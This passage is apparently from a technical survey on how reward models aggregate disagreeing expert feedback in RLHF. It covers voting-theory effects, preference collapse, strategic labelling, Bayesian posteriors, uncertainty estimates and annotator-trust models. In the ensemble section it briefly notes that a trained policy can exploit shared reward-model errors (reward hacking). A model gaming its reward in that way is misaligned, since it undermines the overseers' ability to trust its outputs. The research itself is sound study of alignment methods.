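People who barely care may not choose so consistently. If each student followed a personal Bradley-Terry model, the wealthier students would pick the answer with the grant 27% of the time, and the poorer students would almost always pick it. The overall share would rise to about 41.5% and the gap would shrink to −0.34. This inconsistency helps because it reveals that the majority's preference is weak, but the gap still has the wrong sign.

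Ratings could in principle capture how strongly people feel, because a reward model trained with squared error on their actual utilities would learn the average, which is +3.2 here. But a five-point scale cannot represent a benefit twenty times as large as the cost. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that ignores intensity at least prevents a few judges with strong preferences from outweighing everyone else.

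### How a third answer reverses the order of two others

With only two answers, the Borda count agrees with the majority. Suppose three experts on a panel of five prefer A and two prefer B. The reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. The developer then adds a third answer, C, to the comparisons. The experts keep their preferences between A and B, with the three who prefer A ranking the answers A, B, C and the other two ranking them B, C, A.

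Across all the comparisons, A wins 6 out of 10, B wins 7 and C wins 2. B now has the highest score, about 0.31 above A. The fitted Bradley-Terry model gets all three pairs wrong by a wide margin:

| Comparison | Experts who agree | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three shares. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, and the model fits that win partly by getting the direct contest between A and B wrong. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern of votes. Five people rank colours, and red scores 7 to blue's 6 even though three of them put blue first.

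How often C appears also matters. If A and B are equally common among the answers that a developer samples for comparison, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. C's share depends largely on the language model that generates the answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that such models tend to produce many reworded copies of the same answer. Adding copies can change the scores of other answers, even though the developer learns almost nothing new from the copies about what the experts want.

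There is some case for B's victory. B is nobody's last choice, whereas two experts put A last. Those two also ranked C between B and A, which might mean that they strongly prefer B to A. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and report the classic criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Broad acceptability may be a reasonable aim for a medical panel, but it is harder to justify letting the recommended treatment depend on how many versions of a third answer happened to be in the sample.

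Halpern and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes the scores follow the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many rivals an output beats by majority. A beats both rivals and B beats one, so A returns to first place, but the dissenting votes are discarded.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF performs well despite violating almost all the basic requirements of voting theory. Their defence depends on conditions they consider mild. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports their result that RLHF respects the majority on every pair if a single person labels each comparison. Using one label per comparison is common practice, but the majority is then just one person. The guarantee seems to ensure only that the scores follow the recorded labels, which may differ from what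 most experts would have chosen.

Small panels add another source of instability. If one of the three experts who prefer A is replaced by someone who prefers B, the 3 to 2 result becomes 2 to 3. The majority label flips from A to B, and the gap learned by a reward model trained on every label moves from +0.41 to −0.41. Even if a profession splits 60 to 40 in favour of A, about 32% of randomly chosen panels of five would have a majority for B, compared with about 2% of panels of 101.

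### What trained reward models do with contested pairs

The theorem describes an ideal reward model that can score each output freely, but a real one has to estimate scores for answers that nobody has compared. To see how real models score pairs of answers that people disagree about, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, using either one aggregated label per pair or every annotator's label. They then tested the models on pairs held back from training. The table gives the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher, so 50% would mean no preference.

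| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Annotators diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

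On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more decisive when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every label made the model less confident, but by nearly the same amount on both kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were three or four percentage points lower on contested pairs. A model trained with squared error on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings also had a smaller average gap between the two answers' scores on contested pairs (0.71) than on agreed ones (0.81), but the gap was largest (0.83) where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

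Only 74 MultiPref pairs and 69 HelpSteer2 pairs had strong opposing preferences, so differences of a point or two mean little. The lack of a clear separation is still striking, because a model that fitted each pair perfectly would give the response most annotators preferred a probability of 60% when they split 60/40 and close to 100% when they all agreed.

The models did predict narrower gaps when most annotators saw no difference between the answers, so they may have learned how much two answers differ in qualities that usually matter, such as length or detail, without learning whether people agree on which answer is better. Two very different answers would then get a wide gap, even though such answers are also the most likely to provoke strong opposing preferences.

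A reward model can make worse errors when it scores every answer with the same set of learned weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's fixed features. For some populations of annotators, such a model scores one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the features that distinguish these two answers may have little effect on the total loss. This could not happen if each answer's score could be adjusted independently, because a unanimously preferred answer always has the higher Borda count.

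### From a narrow gap to a near-certain answer

A gap of 0.41 looks modest, but training a policy against the scores can greatly enlarge its effect. How much depends on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy. If training reaches the exact optimum, the ratio between two answers is

chance of A / chance of B = (reference chance of A / reference chance of B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

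Here β is the weight of the penalty. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. Dividing by β therefore multiplies the score gap by 10 to 100. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy gives the majority's answer this often:

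| Split among experts | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Such confidence can be fragile. In the panel of five, with β at 0.1 and only A and B in the data, the policy would choose A 98% of the time. Adding C to the comparisons would make it choose B about 95% of the time, although the experts' opinions of A and B have not changed. Replacing one panel member would have a similar effect.

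Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They also show that a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the trained policy inherits the reference policy's bias. Suppose experts favour answer A over answer B by 51 to 49, but the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time. With β at 0.1, the trained policy would give A about 14% of the time, so most users would get B even though most experts favoured A.

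Strong leanings of this kind appear to be common. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small language models and found that the reference policy often assigned nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair. They suggest that answer length may be the cause, because each additional word lowers the probability of the exact answer.

The method can lead to collapse but does not always do so. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the trained optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference policy and the human responses chosen as the target. The formula also describes completed training, and Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias.

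Amplifying the majority can be useful when the dissent is only noise. Slocum and colleagues suggest that losing this benefit is one reason answer quality fell when they made a policy's outputs much more varied. But the formula contains only the score gap, so it amplifies the majority just as strongly when the disagreement is real.

### How much value can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far the standard method can fall short of maximising people's average utility. It describes the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's pooled comparisons. It measures the shortfall by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst possible population for that method. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 10 means the method may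 deliver only a tenth of what was possible.

They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(s × (u(A) − u(B)))

The number s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. At s = 10, someone who values A at 0.1 more than B picks A 73% of the time. If the difference is 1, they almost always pick A. When each person supplies one comparison, the limits of comparison data give every method a worst-case distortion of at least about s/2, or 5 in this example. Without a constraint keeping the policy close to a reference, the standard method's worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice that lower bound.

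The penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference can make the standard method's worst-case distortion grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing the pairs the distortion has no limit. Nash learning trains on comparisons without first turning them into scores, and its worst-case distortion stays at about s/2 with or without the penalty, so the extra loss is specific to the standard method. These bounds are for the least favourable population the assumptions allow, and real users may lose far less.

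### Why an expert might exaggerate

Voting researchers have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning has the same problem. An expert who knows roughly how colleagues will vote can help a favourite answer by ranking its closest rival lower than it deserves.

If all five experts on the panel label honestly, B comes first with 7 wins and A second with 6. The three experts who favour A think B is better than C. If one of them ranks C above B anyway, B loses a win and ties with A. If two do, A comes first. Their votes between A and B stay the same, so a developer who checked only that pair would not notice the false labels.

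Suppose all three supporters of A now rank B last. The other two experts prefer C to A, so they may respond by ranking C first to stop A from winning. C then has 7 wins, A has 6 and B has 2. The reward model gives its highest score to C, which all five experts place below B in their honest rankings.

Other ways of collecting feedback have similar weaknesses. If annotators report how strongly they feel and the developer averages the results, an expert can gain influence by calling every preferred answer "much better". Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined methods designed for labellers with diverse preferences. In their worst case for one method, a single labeller ruins the policy for everyone else by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about.

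Completely removing labellers' incentive to answer dishonestly can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy delivers at most 1/k of the achievable welfare in the worst case. With five experts, that is at most a fifth. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

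These results concern what experts could gain from manipulation, not how they behave. Manipulation also requires some knowledge of how colleagues will vote, which an annotator who sees random pairs may not have. A crowdworker comparing two poems has little reason to try. A psychiatrist who believes that answers without a disclaimer endanger patients has a stronger motive, and might sincerely consider it part of the job to rate those answers as low as possible.

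## How can feedback be treated as evidence about the goal?

Standard training searches for the single reward function that best fits the experts' labels. A quite different function may fit them nearly as well, but it has no influence on the policy. Bayesian reward learning retains such alternatives by assigning a probability to each of many candidate reward functions. It calculates how likely the experts' labels would be under each candidate, then shifts probability towards the candidates that fit the labels best.

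### From one label to a posterior

The prior is the probability of each candidate before any feedback arrives. The likelihood is the chance that an expert would give the observed answer if a particular candidate were right. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate once the feedback is in:

P(r | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | r) × P(r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all candidates makes the probabilities add up to 1.

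Most of the assumptions about people sit in the likelihood. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where an option with a higher reward is more likely to be the expert's pick:

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum over all options of exp(β × r(option))

The number β stands for the expert's reliability. At 0 the expert picks at random, and at very high values the expert almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

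Suppose a developer considers only two reward functions for the patient with back pain. The first penalises needless treatment and scores waiting 1 point above an immediate scan. The second penalises missed disease and scores the scan 1 point above waiting. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and β is 1. Dr Patel prefers waiting, which has a 73% chance under the first function and a 27% chance under the second, so the probability of the first rises to 73%. If the next doctor agrees with her, it rises to 88%. If the next doctor is instead Dr Moore, who prefers the scan, it falls back to 50%. With β = 3, Dr Patel's label alone would have raised the probability of the first function to 95%.

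The 50% after a split vote represents uncertainty about which doctor is right, even if both doctors are certain and each would repeat their own answer next week. Each candidate is a single reward function that both doctors are assumed to share, so the model can only treat their disagreement as a mistake by one of them.

The same method applies to behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. Someone who switches off a robot chose between switching it off and leaving it running, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that the options are often a guess, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. For example, when a doctor writes a model answer that omits a new blood test, a likelihood that lists the test among the options counts the omission as evidence against it, even though the doctor may never have heard of the test.

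### Ratings, demonstrations and stops

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of feedback in one posterior. It gives each kind its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods, so nobody has to decide by hand how to weight demonstrations against comparisons. The likelihood for comparisons comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

For ratings, the likelihood uses thresholds along the reward scale to represent the rater's standards. An answer gets a 4 if its reward, plus some random error, falls between the thresholds for 4 and 5. If an answer has a reward of 0, a lenient doctor whose threshold for a 4 is −1 has a 73% probability of giving it at least a 4, while a strict doctor whose threshold is +2 has a 12% probability. A low score from the strict doctor is therefore weak evidence against the answer. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of answers a 2 for boundaries, so the band for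 a 2 would be so wide that another 2 would be almost no evidence about the answer's reward. However, MAVRL fits a single set of thresholds to all ratings, so it would need a separate set for each rater to represent these differences.

In a demonstration, the expert performs the task. The likelihood models each step as a choice among all the available steps, each scored by the total reward it leads to if the expert acts as well as possible afterwards. A supervisor can also give feedback by stopping the system. The chance of a stop grows with the system's accumulated shortfall from the best possible behaviour, and one parameter sets how strict the supervisor is. After a shortfall of 0.5, a supervisor with a setting of 1 stops the system 39% of the time, and one with a setting of 0.1 stops it only 5% of the time.

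Calculating the posterior over all possible reward functions is usually infeasible, so MAVRL trains a neural network to approximate it. For each situation and action, the network outputs a mean reward and a variance. Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three small grid worlds and three simulated control tasks. They scaled the scores so that 0 was random behaviour and 100 was roughly the best achievable. With all four kinds of feedback, the trained policies scored 100, 100 and 95 in the grid worlds, compared with 84, 95 and 78 for the best single kind.

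Much of that advantage came from having more data. The combination used 385 pieces of feedback, while no single kind used more than 256. When every version got 64 pieces in total, the combination scored 62, 53 and 46, and the best single kind scored 62, 70 and 75.

A few labels can outweigh hundreds if the likelihood overstates how reliable their source is. In further tests in the grid worlds, the system had one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback. When the demonstrator acted almost at random but the likelihood assumed near-perfection, the score fell from 100 to 38 in one world and to 50 in another. Making the comparisons almost random instead lowered the score by no more than 10%.

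Baur and colleagues simulated all of this feedback instead of collecting it from people. They generated it from one true reward function, using essentially the same formulas that the system then used to interpret it. The tests show that the inference can recover a shared goal from several kinds of evidence, but they include no experts who want different things. The team lists real feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, as future work.

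### What the expert thinks the system can do

Two experts with the same values can also give different labels because they disagree about how capable the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better only if the car steers perfectly. A person who prefers it may be impatient or may trust the car to steer well.

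Their proposed likelihood therefore scores an action by how well things would go if the system afterwards behaved as the labeller expects. In a grid world with two cliffs, they simulated labellers who were wrong about how often the system moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, labels from someone who thought it did so 10% of the time led to an average return of −10.9, compared with −7.4 for someone with the correct belief. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, labels from someone who assumed perfect control gave a better result than those from someone with the correct belief, 3.1 against 1.5.

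Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a simulated car driving either well or badly, and asked them to compare 15 other pairs of clips, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the bad driving leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the bad driving would give the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

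These were members of the public judging a car, but experts have such beliefs too. Psychiatrist C wanted an explicit disclaimer partly because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is. If C came to think that a system could find this out, C might insist less on the disclaimer without any change in values. A reward model that does not account for such beliefs would treat C's labels as a fixed preference for disclaimers.

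In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) likewise propose modelling what evaluators believe about a system's behaviour to interpret their feedback, and they analyse the ambiguity that remains. Some ambiguity is hard to avoid, since a preference for the inland road fits both a cautious person who trusts the car and an impatient one who doesn't. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limitations or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. Either would at least give experts a common picture of what they are judging.

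### Twenty experts against ten

Suppose thirty experts compare answers A and B, and twenty prefer A. A developer assumes that one answer is truly better, that each expert independently picks it 80% of the time, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better one beforehand. The odds in favour of A are then

(0.8²⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.8¹⁰ × 0.2²⁰) = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

The model gives odds of more than a million to one in favour of A, although a third of the experts voted for B. Each vote for B cancels one vote for A, so only the margin of ten affects the odds. Votes of 10 to 0 and 510 to 500 would give the same odds.

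The confidence comes mainly from the assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability | Odds for A | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| Two-thirds | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | over 99.9999999% |

If the developer instead starts by treating every reliability between 50% and 100% as equally plausible, then updates that estimate using the votes, the odds drop to about 27 to 1. The votes are the same, so the gap between these odds and the earlier million to one comes from the noise assumption.

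A different model estimates the share of all such experts who prefer A, without assuming a single truth. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before this vote, the posterior is a Beta(21, 11) distribution, with a mean of 21/32, or about 66%, and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The probability that most experts prefer A is then 96.5%.

The two models' results differ more as data accumulates. With 200 votes against 100, the second model gives a share of about 67%, plus or minus 3 points. The first gives odds of 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits, even though experts who were 80% reliable would produce this much dissent less than once in ten million times. The first model's posterior only compares A with B, so it doesn't show that both fit the data badly.

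The second model describes only the profession's opinion. A developer can't tell from a share of 66% whether the minority made mistakes or applied another standard. If the developer needs to know which answer is medically correct, they would still have to decide how far to trust that opinion.

### Which doubts would more data remove?

Uncertainty about the next expert's vote has a part that more data should remove and a part that it should not. Let q be the chance that the next expert prefers A. The posterior gives a range of possible values for q, and the variance of the vote splits exactly:

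variance of the vote = variance of q + average of q × (1 − q)

The first term is estimation uncertainty. The second, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation that would remain if q were known. For the model of shares, the vote of 20 to 10 gives 0.226 = 0.007 + 0.219, so only 3% of the variance comes from having too few labels. Researchers often replace variance with entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The same vote then gives 0.928 = 0.022 + 0.906.

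For the model with one truth and 80% reliability, the variance is 0.160, and only about two millionths of that comes from having too few labels. Both models therefore put almost all the uncertainty into the second term, which represents mistakes in one model and a lasting split in the other. The formula separates uncertainty due to a shortage of data from all other uncertainty, but it cannot distinguish noise from true disagreement.

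*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) further objects that the two terms are only the model's own estimates of what more data would do, and can be badly wrong. Before any votes arrive, the model of shares estimates the irreducible part at 0.167. The correct figure is 0 if all experts prefer A, and 0.25 if they are evenly divided.

The paper proposes a stricter definition of reducible uncertainty: the difference between the current uncertainty and the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data, given a particular learning method and way of gathering data. What counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the developer collects. More anonymous votes would not change the split between the experts, but telling them more about the patient might narrow it.

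### Why separately trained reward models can agree

Reward models have too many parameters for developers to compute an exact posterior, so they often train an ensemble of several reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. They use the spread of the models' predictions to measure estimation uncertainty. If each model could freely fit its own random resample of the thirty votes, its estimate of the share preferring A would typically differ from 67% by about 9 points, close to the exact posterior's spread of 8 points. With 3,000 votes in the same proportion, the spread would be about 1 point, even though the experts would be just as divided.

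Ensembles can also agree when they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on comparisons of summaries. Another reward model, trained on the full dataset, generated the labels so that the correct probabilities were known. The spread between members was only weakly related to their error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Requesting labels where the members disagreed most was no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

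Starting from separately pretrained models helps, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?*, but even those ensembles shared some errors that a policy could exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why the spread misses such errors. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part. For J members,

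variance of the average score's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

The second line does not include the shared error. If five members have a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, their disagreement is only 0.08, but the error variance of their average is 1.02. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the average is much more accurate, with an error variance of only 0.2, even though the disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.8.

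Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate members would give if long answers really were that much better. Finding the error therefore requires outside evidence about quality. Adding members does not help either. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy that the biased average reward would produce. Majority voting before training could cause such a bias, because every member then learns from labels with the dissent removed.

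*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) directly compared image-recognition models' uncertainty with human disagreement, using two collections of images with several annotators each. For a single model, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55. The models all agreed on some pairs of related categories that people disputed.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The first is an ensemble of small output networks on top of a fixed language model. The second is an ensemble of several sets of added weights that adjust all the language model's layers. The third repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The fourth calculates an approximate posterior for the weights of a single final layer. The researchers trained these on between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, using language models with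 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although they used the two methods that needed the most computing power only with models of up to 4 billion.

Each method gives every answer a range of plausible rewards. In the comparison, a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. Confident correct predictions raise a method's place in the main ranking, and confident wrong ones lower it. No method was best in every case. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and the two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains shrank as the models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. They did not test whether the estimates improve a policy trained on the rewards.

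According to its appendix, the comparison assumes that all the randomness is in the labels and none is in the reward. Each answer therefore has one true score, which is uncertain only because data is limited. If experts preferred answer A to answer B by two to one, such a model would learn that A scores about 0.69 higher. With enough labels, the ranges for the two scores would shrink until they no longer overlapped, and the model would count as confident that A is better even though a third of the experts still preferred B.

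## Can a model learn which experts to trust?

The odds calculated from a vote of twenty experts against ten rested on the assumption that all thirty were equally reliable. If a developer records which expert gave each label, they can instead estimate each expert's reliability separately. Without an answer key, they have to base these estimates on how often each expert agrees with the others. This works well if the experts are all trying to give the same answer, but badly if a competent minority wants a different one.

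### Crowd-labelling models

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the correct labels and each judge's error rates together. It starts from a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each judge departs from it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to judges with fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Suppose three doctors say whether an answer is safe, and the method currently puts their accuracy at 90%, 60% and 60%. If the first says yes and the other two say no, the odds in favour of yes are

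(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The answer is therefore 80% likely to be safe, although most of the doctors said otherwise.

The Dawid-Skene method can also learn that a judge makes one kind of mistake more than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated judges like this, with three labels per item. The method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. But it measures a judge's accuracy by agreement with other judges, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels".

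Later models added detail. GLAD (2009) allows for some items being harder than others. In the version given by *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the chance of a correct label is σ(ability × ease), so a judge with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 2 and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. Crowd-BT (2013) brought the idea to comparisons by giving each judge a probability q of answering the right way round:

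P(judge prefers A) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

A judge with q = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with q = 0.5 guesses, and one with q = 0 reverses every preference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crowd-BT needs some questions with known answers to set the starting values of q. The paper's own method needs no such questions and multiplies the score gap by a competence between −1 and 1. These comparison models score a fixed list of items, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared.

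### How TriTrust-PBRL sets trust

TriTrust-PBRL applies the same idea to a neural reward model. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed it for experts who compare clips of a simulated robot. Write ΔR for the gap R(A) − R(B) between the scores of two clips, and α for the trust in one particular expert, which plays the role of the earlier reliability β but can also be negative. Then

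P(expert prefers A) = σ(α × ΔR)

If A scores 2 points higher than B, an expert with α = 1 picks A 88% of the time and one with α = −1 picks it 12% of the time. A vote for B from the second expert is therefore as good a reason to score A higher as a vote for A from the first.

Training adjusts the reward model and every α together so that the observed labels become more probable. Let y be 1 if the expert chose A and 0 if the expert chose B. The gradient, which shows how the loss changes as α rises, is

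gradient for α = sum over the expert's comparisons of (σ(α × ΔR) − y) × ΔR

Training moves α in the opposite direction to the gradient. If an expert has α = 0 and clip A scores 1 point higher than clip B, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If the expert picks A, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 and α rises. If the expert picks B, the gradient is +0.5 and α falls. For an expert who picks at random, these steps cancel out on average. If that expert had started at α = 1, the predicted chance of choosing A would be 73%, but the expert would pick A only 50% of the time, so the average gradient would be +0.23 and α would fall back towards zero. An expert who usually picks the lower-scoring clip pushes α below zero, and training then treats each of that expert's choices as evidence for the other clip.

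Doubling every α and halving every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. TriTrust-PBRL therefore divides each trust value by the largest one, so the values stay between −1 and 1. It also reduces the influence of experts whose trust is near zero.

### Two opposite rewards that fit equally well

The labels depend only on the product of α and ΔR, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. A reward model that ranks every clip backwards and gives every honest expert a negative α therefore fits the labels exactly as well as the correct one, and more labels of the same kind cannot settle which is right. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the only other ambiguity is a constant that can be added to every score without effect.

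TriTrust-PBRL's starting point determines which of the two it reaches. Every clip begins with a score of zero and every expert with the same trust, so the first training step is roughly an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to everyone's labels. The larger group of experts, reliable or reversed, sets the direction of the scores, and later steps raise trust in the experts who agree with that direction. The method therefore needs more reliable experts than reversed ones. Random experts add little in either direction, so the method should still work with four reliable, three reversed and three random experts.

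The researchers tested this on simulated experts whose true reward they knew. They counted a run as successful if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. The table shows how often this happened over 200 runs for each group.

| Experts | All scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
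| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures in the right-hand column to the arbitrary direction of the random scores. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, and 18% is far below that. A likelier cause is that each α starts at only 0.01, so the first step can make all of them negative. The reward model would then learn the reverse of every expert's labels, which gives the wrong result when most experts are reliable and the right one when most are reversed.

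With the zero start, the team also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts. The learned reward pointed the right way in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and in roughly half when the two were tied. It was backwards when reversed experts were in the majority.

### Four control tasks

The full system also trained policies on four simulated control tasks. In the main comparisons, three of the four experts were reliable and the fourth gave reversed or random labels. The baselines were PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally, and RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the effect of individual wrong labels.

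With one reversed expert, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded 85% of the time on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target. RIME succeeded about half as often, PEBBLE and MCP almost never, and a policy trained on the true reward every time. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, while no baseline exceeded 570. On a door-opening task, its success rate stayed high while PEBBLE's fell sharply. The differences were smaller when the fourth expert was random, because random labels do not push the reward in a consistent wrong direction.

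In a walking task, reversed labels were more useful than random ones when there were few comparisons. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random experts, the average return was 263. Replacing one random expert with a reversed one raised it to 533, because the system could flip the reversed labels and learn from them. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In another test with two reliable, two random and one reversed expert, the full method reached about 950, while a version using Crowd-BT's formula levelled off at about 850 and then dropped to roughly 700 near the end.

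These experts were all computer programs, and the reversed one had preferences exactly opposite to the true reward. No two experts labelled the same pair, so the proof about overlapping comparisons does not apply to the control tasks.

### When distrust is justified

The approach suits careless, mistaken or malicious labels. A tired doctor who clicks at random should have little influence on the reward, and someone who deliberately sabotages the labels should not be able to push it in the direction they intend. Reversal also suits an honest expert who has misunderstood the instructions. In the study of three psychiatrists, the scoring guide defined 5 on the harm scales as no harm. A rater who took 5 to mean severe harm would have scored carefully but in the wrong direction, and reversing those labels would recover information that a filter would discard.

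When a question has a correct answer, even fairly simple methods can rank annotators by expertise without seeing it. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise value per annotator while training a language model on their labels, and it ranked the simulated annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. The values were less reliable when questions had only two options, as preference comparisons usually do. On one such dataset, it estimated an annotator's expertise as 0.28 when the true value was 0.9.

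### Giving less weight to split votes

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to language models. Its algorithm, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be A, B or a tie. RGPO estimates how often each annotator reports each of these correctly and averages the three rates into a reliability score. It then infers the most probable true preference and discards the comparison if that is a tie.

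It also weights the remaining comparisons by how far reliable annotators agree. Let H be the entropy of their votes, weighted by reliability, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply weights rise with agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. An even split still gets 0.5 whatever the value of λ, so the formula can never reduce a contested comparison to less than half the weight of a unanimous one.

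Discarding ties is more drastic. Simple pooling of the votes classed 12% of comparisons as ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while RGPO classed 29% as ties in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues see the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would only have confused the model. But some may be pairs on which careful people want different things, and removing them leaves the policy with no guidance on those questions.

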